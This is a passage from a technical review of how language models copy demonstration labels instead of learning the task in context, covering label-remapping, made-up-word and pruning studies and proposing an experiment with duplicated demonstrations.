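Hiding the target's vectors improved accuracy by 1.6 to 3.5 points on three of the four. On MMLU, training with the answer visible was hardly better than an ordinary prompt. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model had been retrieving the answer instead of learning the task. They did not measure retrieval directly, but this is the best evidence here that a target in its own context makes training less useful. The effect may be larger than measured, because the mask does not block the indirect path through later demonstrations.

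On ARC, hiding the target lowered accuracy, but only by about 5 of 400 tasks. Most ARC tasks have fewer than four demonstrations, so leaving one out removes a large part of the context. Lu and colleagues suggest that this loss outweighed the benefit of hiding the target.

Leaving the target example out of the context is not enough if the pool contains near-copies of it. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) deals with this problem in robots that learn from recorded movements. Each recording contains many overlapping segments, so neighbouring segments are almost identical. The method excludes the target's whole recording, because near-copies would teach the model to rely on an almost exact match that is never available in use. For text, the equivalent would be to exclude all paraphrases of the target, or all examples from the same conversation.

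Contrastive training encourages label copying when it adds a paraphrase of the input with the true label to the context. This makes sense for a translation model whose users will supply near-copies, provided that most training contexts don't contain one. It would be less useful for a classifier that will mostly receive new inputs, because its context would rarely include a near-copy.

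## How copying is told apart from learning the mapping

An experiment can distinguish copying from learning the mapping only when the two lead to different answers. They do so with the duplicate with a wrong label and in the shuffled contexts of Malu and colleagues.

Some answers match the copied label by chance, so the raw number of matches overstates copying. Let r be the share of answers that match the label available for copying, and r₀ the share that would match if the model never copied. If the model copies on a fraction c of prompts, then

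r = c + (1 − c)r₀, which gives c = (r − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

With four equally common labels, r₀, the match rate expected without copying, is 0.25. If 40% of a model's answers match the label of a demonstration chosen without regard to the query, the model is copying that label on about 20% of prompts. Models rarely guess evenly, so running the same queries without that demonstration gives a better estimate of r₀.

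### A test with made-up words

In the made-up-word test by Yang and colleagues, the prompt defines four endings and shows three combinations of them. A model asked for "big many wug" could reach four different answers:

| Answer | How a model could reach it |
|---|---|
| wug-or-nak | Combine the endings for big and many (correct) |
| wug-or-um | Reuse the endings of "big one zud" |
| wug-il-nak | Reuse the endings of "small many vok" |
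| wug-il-um | Reuse the endings of "small one gib" |

Every prompt has new words and endings, so memorised answers don't help. Yang and colleagues treat wug-or-um as the copied answer and compare its probability, p_c, with that of the correct answer, p_r:

P(copy) = p_c / (p_c + p_r)

If p_c is 0.02 and p_r is 0.06, P(copy) is 0.25. If the two probabilities are equal, P(copy) is 0.5. The margin ln p_r − ln p_c expresses the same comparison and is 1.1 nats in the first example.

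Six of the 17 models had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight had 0.30 or less, and three were in between. The table shows five of the 17.

| Model | P(copy) | Correct answer ranks first of four | Writes the correct answer | Writes the copied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.91 | 3% | 1% | 13% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% | 47% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.50 | 34% | 6% | 5% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% | 4% |
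| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% | 0% |

Model size doesn't explain the split, since Pythia 12B copied and Qwen3 1.7B did not. Training length may explain part of it. The Pythia models saw about 300 billion tokens, and OLMo-2 7B still preferred the copied answer at that point in its training. But OLMoE, a related model, still preferred it after 5 trillion tokens.

P(copy) shows only which of two answers is more likely under the model, even if both are unlikely, so it is not the rate at which the model copies. Pythia 410M scored 0.91 but wrote the copied answer in only 13% of prompts. In 56%, it wrote a single ending and stopped.

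It is also unclear how much the preference depends on similarity. "Big one" and "small many" each share one word with "big many", and Yang and colleagues call "big one" the closest example because it shares the first word. In a version with real noun endings from Southern Quechua, models did not consistently prefer the closest example's answer over the other half-matching example's answer. P(copy) may therefore partly measure a preference for any combination that has already appeared.

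### Which words control the answer

To find out what the answer depended on, Yang and colleagues left the prompt unchanged but blocked attention from the position before the answer to either the ending "um" in the closest example or the word "many" in the question. They then measured the change in the margin.

In Pythia 2.8B, blocking "um" raised the margin from −2.1 to +2.6 nats, which reversed the preference. In Qwen3 8B, blocking "many" lowered it from +8.9 to −1.5 nats, while blocking the ending changed it by only 0.9. Blocking two unrelated lines changed the average margin by less than 0.3 nats in every model tested, so the large effects did not come merely from editing the attention mask.

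Pythia's preference could reverse without the model being able to produce the right answer. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the internal vector at "many" with the vector from a prompt that asked for "one". The Pythia models then wrote the newly requested combination in 59% to 69% of prompts when it was among the examples, but in at most 8% when it was not. They could use the question to find a matching example, but they could rarely produce a combination that the prompt had not shown. Models with a low P(copy) had success rates of 26% to 91% on unseen combinations.

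### When control shifts during training

OLMo-2 7B has many public checkpoints, so Yang and colleagues could follow these abilities as they developed. They estimated the times by fitting curves to the checkpoints, except for the shift in influence, which happened somewhere between two checkpoints.

| Training tokens | What had changed |
|---|---|
| 11 billion | The model's answers usually began with the right made-up word |
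| 76 billion | It usually gave the right ending for words like "big" |
| 224 billion | It wrote half of the combinations that the prompt had shown |
| 338 billion | It usually gave the right ending for words like "many" |
| 336 to 630 billion | The requested word began to affect the margin more than the closest ending |
| 1.46 trillion | The correct answer ranked first in more than 25% of prompts |
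| 3.59 trillion | The model wrote the correct answer in 15% of prompts |

Copying leads to a particular wrong answer, so accuracy began below the 25% expected from guessing. A score well below 25% is therefore evidence of a strategy.

Yang and colleagues conclude that what controls the answer changes long before accuracy improves. The gap is real, but part of it comes from using different thresholds. P(copy) also fell below 0.5 at the 630-billion-token checkpoint, so the preference between the two main answers changed at about the same time as the influence of the words. Accuracy took longer to improve because the correct answer also had to score higher than the other two answers.

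The order was not universal either. When the prompts used short codes instead of word endings, the shift in influence and the rise in accuracy happened at about the same time. In an older OLMo model, which of the two words had more influence kept changing until after accuracy had passed chance. Seven of the 17 training runs that Yang and colleagues followed ended above chance, and in all seven the requested word first became the stronger influence by the time accuracy passed chance.

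### Suppressing copying and teaching the alternative

Yang and colleagues tested whether SmolLM2 would give the correct answer if it were prevented from copying. They trained the 360-million-parameter model further, with a penalty on ten attention heads that favoured the copied answer. These heads' attention to the closest ending fell from about a third of their total to less than 1%. P(copy) was 0.56 and 0.57 in the two runs, compared with 0.90 for the released model, but the model never wrote the correct answer.

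Yang and colleagues got much better results by replacing 3% of the training text with synthetic documents that define endings and then ask for combinations of them. After about a billion tokens, the same model wrote the correct answer in 71% of prompts in one run and 84% in the other. A version with 1.7 billion parameters reached 99%, but only 1% when the synthetic documents were swapped for real ones that define a term and later use it.

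In one variant of the training documents, every combination the model had to produce had already appeared with a different made-up word, so the model could have copied both endings from one example. The small model still learned to produce unseen combinations, in 65% and 77% of test prompts. Being able to copy the answer during training therefore doesn't necessarily stop a model from learning the rule.

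It may delay the learning, though. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B on prompts of this kind, the model first came to depend much more on the closest example. After 250 steps, blocking that example's ending changed the margin by about 31 nats, and P(copy) was 0.83. By step 500, the correct answer ranked first in half of the prompts, and from step 1,000 onward it ranked first in 70% to 78%.

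Five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned the made-up-word test after similar training, but none improved reliably on other tasks that require combining rules. Yang and colleagues got the opposite result with another kind of training. They fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 on exercises containing definitions of labels or rules, followed by questions about them. With made-up labels, its accuracy rose by 17.6 points on TREC, the question-classification task, and 17.2 on DBpedia, where the task is to classify encyclopedia entries, while P(copy) stayed the same. A model's score on made-up words is therefore weak evidence about how it would learn labels such as foo and bar.

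### Three ways to label the same demonstrations

A different approach keeps the demonstrations and changes only their labels. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, tested models that accept images on tasks with four classes, such as aeroplanes, birds and cats. Each prompt had one of three kinds of label:

- **Standard labels** are the true names of the classes.
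- **Shuffled labels** are the same names, reassigned at random among the demonstrations.
- **Remapped labels** are arbitrary words, with one word for each class.

Different strategies should give different patterns of accuracy:

| What the model does | Standard | Shuffled | Remapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses knowledge from pretraining | High | High | Chance |
| Learns the mapping from the prompt | High | Lower | High |
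| Copies the label of the most similar image | High | Lower | High |
| Copies the most recent label | Chance | Chance | Chance |

Rostami treats above-chance accuracy with remapped labels as proof that a model has learned the mapping in the prompt. Such accuracy does prove that the model used the demonstrations, but the second and third rows are identical, so the model may only have copied labels from similar images. It could not have copied them from exact duplicates, because no query was among the demonstrations.

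The table gives accuracy on a set of small photographs, first with no demonstrations and then with 16 for the two Qwen2-VL models and 8 for the other two.

| Model | Standard labels | Remapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 94% → 44% | 28% → 35% |
| SmolVLM 2B | 80% → 73% | 28% → 31% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 96% → 79% | 32% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 96% → 96% | 24% → 61% |

Correctly labelled demonstrations made Qwen2-VL 2B much worse at a task it could already do. They made SmolVLM only slightly worse, but it didn't learn the arbitrary labels. Doing a familiar task well when demonstrations are present is a separate ability from learning new labels from them. A test with ordinary labels would not have shown that SmolVLM was barely using the demonstrations.

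Shuffling the labels made little difference to Qwen2-VL 2B. That could mean the model relied on knowledge from pretraining or copied labels blindly, since neither depends on which image has which label. To distinguish the two, Rostami measured the copy rate, the share of answers that match the label of the most recent demonstration. The expected rate without copying is 25%.

With one demonstration, the copy rate was 83% and accuracy was 43%. By the formula above, the model copied on about 77% of prompts. A copied label is right a quarter of the time. If the model was otherwise as accurate as it had been without demonstrations, its accuracy should have been

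0.77 × 0.25 + 0.23 × 0.94 = 41%

This is very close to the observed figure, so copying can explain almost all of the loss. But because the prompt contains only one label, the result doesn't show that the model is more likely to copy the most recent label than earlier ones.

With more demonstrations, the copy rate was only about 35% to 42%, which implies copying on 13% to 23% of prompts. The same calculation predicts an accuracy of 78% to 85%, but the model scored 44% to 61%. Rostami attributes the lost accuracy almost entirely to copying the latest label. That fits the result with one demonstration, but with more demonstrations, most of the loss must have another cause. The model may have copied earlier labels, which the copy rate does not count. Once all four labels are in the prompt, any valid wrong answer matches one of them, so counting matches with any label would not show whether the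 model had copied.

Rostami also tested four commercial models. With standard labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, fell from 88% with no demonstrations to 12% with four, then partly recovered. It still learned remapped labels. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts with remapped labels also told the models to answer in one word, and the standard-label results came from a single run.

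Suitable training helped, as it did in the experiments with made-up words. Rostami added a small set of trainable parameters to the part of Qwen2-VL 2B that passes image information to the language model, and trained them on drawings of shapes with remapped labels. Accuracy on new prompts of this kind rose from 39% to 91%. The same training applied to the last third of the layers lowered accuracy to 8%. When the added parameters also covered the early and middle layers, training on shapes alone raised accuracy on photographs from about chance to 71%, so the improvement transferred to different images and labels.

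### Neurons that favour copied answers

Evidence from inside a model can help when its answers are ambiguous. Ali and colleagues used their vowel-counting task to look for neurons that make a model more likely to copy. They generated 400 prompts, each with two examples whose labels differed from each other and from the correct answer to the query.

They concentrated on prompts where the model wrongly gave one of the labels. For each neuron, they gradually raised its weights from zero to their normal values and added up the effect on the gap between the probabilities of the copied and correct answers. This is the method of integrated gradients. In symbols, for a neuron with normal weights ŵ, the score is

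ŵ ∫₀¹ (∂|P(copied) − P(correct)| / ∂w) dα, with the derivative taken at w = αŵ

For example, if the copied answer is 0.5 more probable than the correct one with the neuron on, and 0.2 more probable with it off, the neuron's score is 0.3. Ali and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps and combined the scores across prompts.

They then set the highest-scoring neurons' weights to zero, a step called pruning. They tried removing between 1% and 10% of one layer's neurons, and kept the layer and percentage that gave the best accuracy on 100 vowel-counting prompts held back for this purpose. The same pruned model then attempted 18 other tasks with one to four demonstrations. Accuracy usually rose, sometimes by a great deal:

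| Model and task | Demonstrations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B, change a letter to lower case | 2 | 24% | 83% |
| GPT-2 Small, give the next letter | 2 | 17% | 55% |
| BLOOM 560M, give the past tense | 2 | 44% | 58% |
| OPT 2.7B, name a country's capital | 2 | 40% | 45% |
| GPT-2 Medium, give the last item in a list | 2 | 78% | 75% |
| BLOOM 560M, name the continent of a place | 4 | 66% | 63% |

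The exceptions were small, and the last two rows show typical ones. Pruning the same number of random neurons mostly had little effect, but Ali and colleagues ran this control on only three models and two tasks. In one case it raised GPT-2 Small from 24% to 34%, while pruning the selected neurons raised it to 53%. The benefit of pruning the selected neurons shrank with more demonstrations. It also made most models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose most for Llama 3 8B, from 5.18 to 5.82.

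Some copying errors are chance matches, so it is harder to say how much of these gains comes from less copying. The correct counts ranged from one to eight. If a model's errors were spread evenly across the seven wrong counts, 14% would match a single label in the prompt, 29% would match one of two different labels, and 57% would match one of four. With one demonstration, copying errors made up 75% to 99% of all errors in eight of the nine models, far above the 14% expected by chance. The range was 38% to 78% with two demonstrations and 68% to 91% with four, so the evidence of copying is strongest with one. Models probably also give small numbers more often than large ones, which would make chance matches more common than these estimates.

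A fall in the number of copying errors is also weak evidence by itself, because anything that makes a model more accurate leaves fewer errors. The share of errors that are copies is more informative. On an object-counting task, pruning Llama 3 8B lowered this share from 10–24% to 4–15%. Pruning therefore reduced copying in particular, but most of the model's errors on this task were not copies even before pruning.

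Pruning barely affected the model's ability to look things up. On tests that require finding specific items in long texts, Llama 3.1 averaged 98.4% before pruning and 98.2% after. Ali and colleagues also found that the top induction heads contributed slightly more to predictions after pruning. The pruned neurons therefore seem to be involved in blind copying, as one would expect given that the vowel-counting prompts had no matching inputs. Removing them might do little to stop a model from finding an earlier copy of the battery review and repeating its label.

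### What an induction score leaves out

Researchers often look for copying by giving each attention head an induction score. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, the score comes from 50,000 sequences that each contain the same 500 random tokens twice. For token i in the second copy, it measures how much attention the head gives to token i + 1 in the first copy, and then averages over the sequence:

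score = average over i of A(second copy of token i → first copy of token i + 1)

A score of 1 would mean the head always puts all its attention on the token that should come next. But the score measures only attention, not what the head passes on or whether the rest of the model uses it.

The study tested whether these heads mattered by switching off the top 2% in each layer, with a minimum of one, and comparing the result with switching off the same number of random heads. Some models were trained only on natural text, and others were also trained on short repeated sequences. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or giving the next item in a series.

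| Parameters | Natural text, top heads off | Natural text, random heads off | With repeated sequences, top heads off | With repeated sequences, random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

The top heads mattered more than random ones in every model. The study also concludes that models trained on natural text relied on these heads most, even though the repeated sequences were designed to strengthen induction. But if the change from switching off random heads is subtracted, the 0.5-billion-parameter model relied on its top heads more after training with repeated sequences (14.1 points) than without them (10.4). Switching off random heads also produced a 17% improvement, which suggests a lot of noise.

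In the same study, the strongest induction heads had scores close to 1 in the smallest model and below 0.5 in the largest. Yet shuffling the labels in the demonstrations reduced the accuracy of only the largest model. The smallest model seemed to make less use of the labels, though its accuracy may also have been too low to fall further. Either way, its high scores were a poor guide to whether it was learning from the demonstrations.

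A high score can identify heads worth testing. Yang and colleagues took the 16 highest-scoring heads in Pythia 2.8B and replaced their outputs at the answer position with outputs from other prompts. The model then wrote combinations already shown in the prompt 56% of the time, down from 81%, so these heads helped it copy. Its success with unseen combinations rose only from 5% to 11%, so weakening copying gave the model little other ability, as with the attention penalty.

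### A test for repeated demonstrations

Nobody has yet combined these methods to test whether repeated demonstrations make a model copy labels, and whether this makes it worse at new inputs. A suitable experiment could use four kinds of prompt. Each would end with the reviews d1 to d4, correctly labelled, and then a query. Only the four demonstrations before them would differ:

| Prompt | First four demonstrations |
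|---|---|
| Unique | Four other reviews, two labelled foo and two bar |
| Duplicated | d1 to d4 with their correct labels |
| Contradictory | d1 to d4, with the labels of d3 and d4 exchanged |
| Unlabelled | d1 to d4, with "unknown" in place of every label |

The prompts should have the same number of tokens. The first three contain four foo and four bar labels, so a bias towards frequent labels can't explain a difference between them. The unlabelled prompt has fewer labels, but they are also balanced. The order of the reviews should vary, and foo should mean praise in half of the prompts and complaint in the other half.

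**Copying at the second copy.** The contradictory prompt gives the first copy of d3 the wrong label, foo. If the model looks up that label, the correct label, bar, should become less likely at the second copy of d3. Because the wrong label also changes the evidence about complaints in general, the second copy of d2, a complaint with the correct label in both copies, provides a comparison. With invented margins in nats, the calculation is:

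| | Duplicated | Contradictory | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of d3 | +3.0 | −2.0 | −5.0 |
| Second copy of d2 | +3.0 | +2.0 | −1.0 |

The effect of matching d3 with its own first copy is the difference between the two changes, 4.0 nats. If both margins fell by the same amount, the model would be using the labels as evidence about complaints in general. If neither changed, the model would not be using the altered labels, and there would be no sign of a lookup.

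The next step is to stop the second copy of d3 from attending to the label of the first copy, while leaving the rest of the first copy visible. If the 4.0-nat effect disappears, the model was reading the label directly. If part of it remains, the label is probably reaching d3 through the demonstrations in between. The control instead blocks the second copy of d3 from attending to the first label of d2. This removes the same number of connections, so it shows how much the edit itself disturbs the model.

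To measure the effect on new inputs, the experimenter should use new reviews as queries. Some, such as "My parcel never came", should share no informative words with the demonstrations. Others, such as "The battery lasted for weeks", should resemble a review that has the opposite label. For these queries, the experimenter would block each of the four second copies from attending to the label on its first copy, but let the query attend to everything. This would remove only the connections that Gong and colleagues wanted to cut, whereas their sliding window also made other changes.

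| Result on new reviews | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Duplicated is worse than unlabelled, and blocking removes the gap | Looking up labels at the second copies makes the model worse at using the mapping |
| Duplicated is worse than unlabelled, and blocking changes nothing | The extra labels do harm in another way, perhaps by drawing the query's attention |
| Duplicated and unlabelled are equal, but unique is better | The repeated prompts lack variety, and copying does no measurable harm |
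| Duplicated is better than unlabelled | The extra labels help, perhaps by making the possible answers clearer |
| Only queries like the battery that lasted get worse with duplication | Repetition makes the model rely more on similar wording |

The contradictory prompt would be a poor test of whether copying hurts performance on new inputs, because a model that learns well from its demonstrations should also do worse when some of them are wrong.

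The model could show a large copying effect at the second copies without losing any accuracy on new reviews. Duplication could also lower accuracy on new reviews even if changing the first label of d3 had no special effect at its second copy. In that case, something other than input-matched copying would have to explain the loss.

The experiment needs a model that labels new reviews correctly well over half the time with the unique prompt, since a model whose accuracy is already near chance can't get much worse. The experiment also needs enough prompts to detect small effects. If the difference between two conditions has a standard deviation of 1 nat across prompts, 400 sets of reviews would give the average difference to within about 0.1 nats, with 95% confidence.
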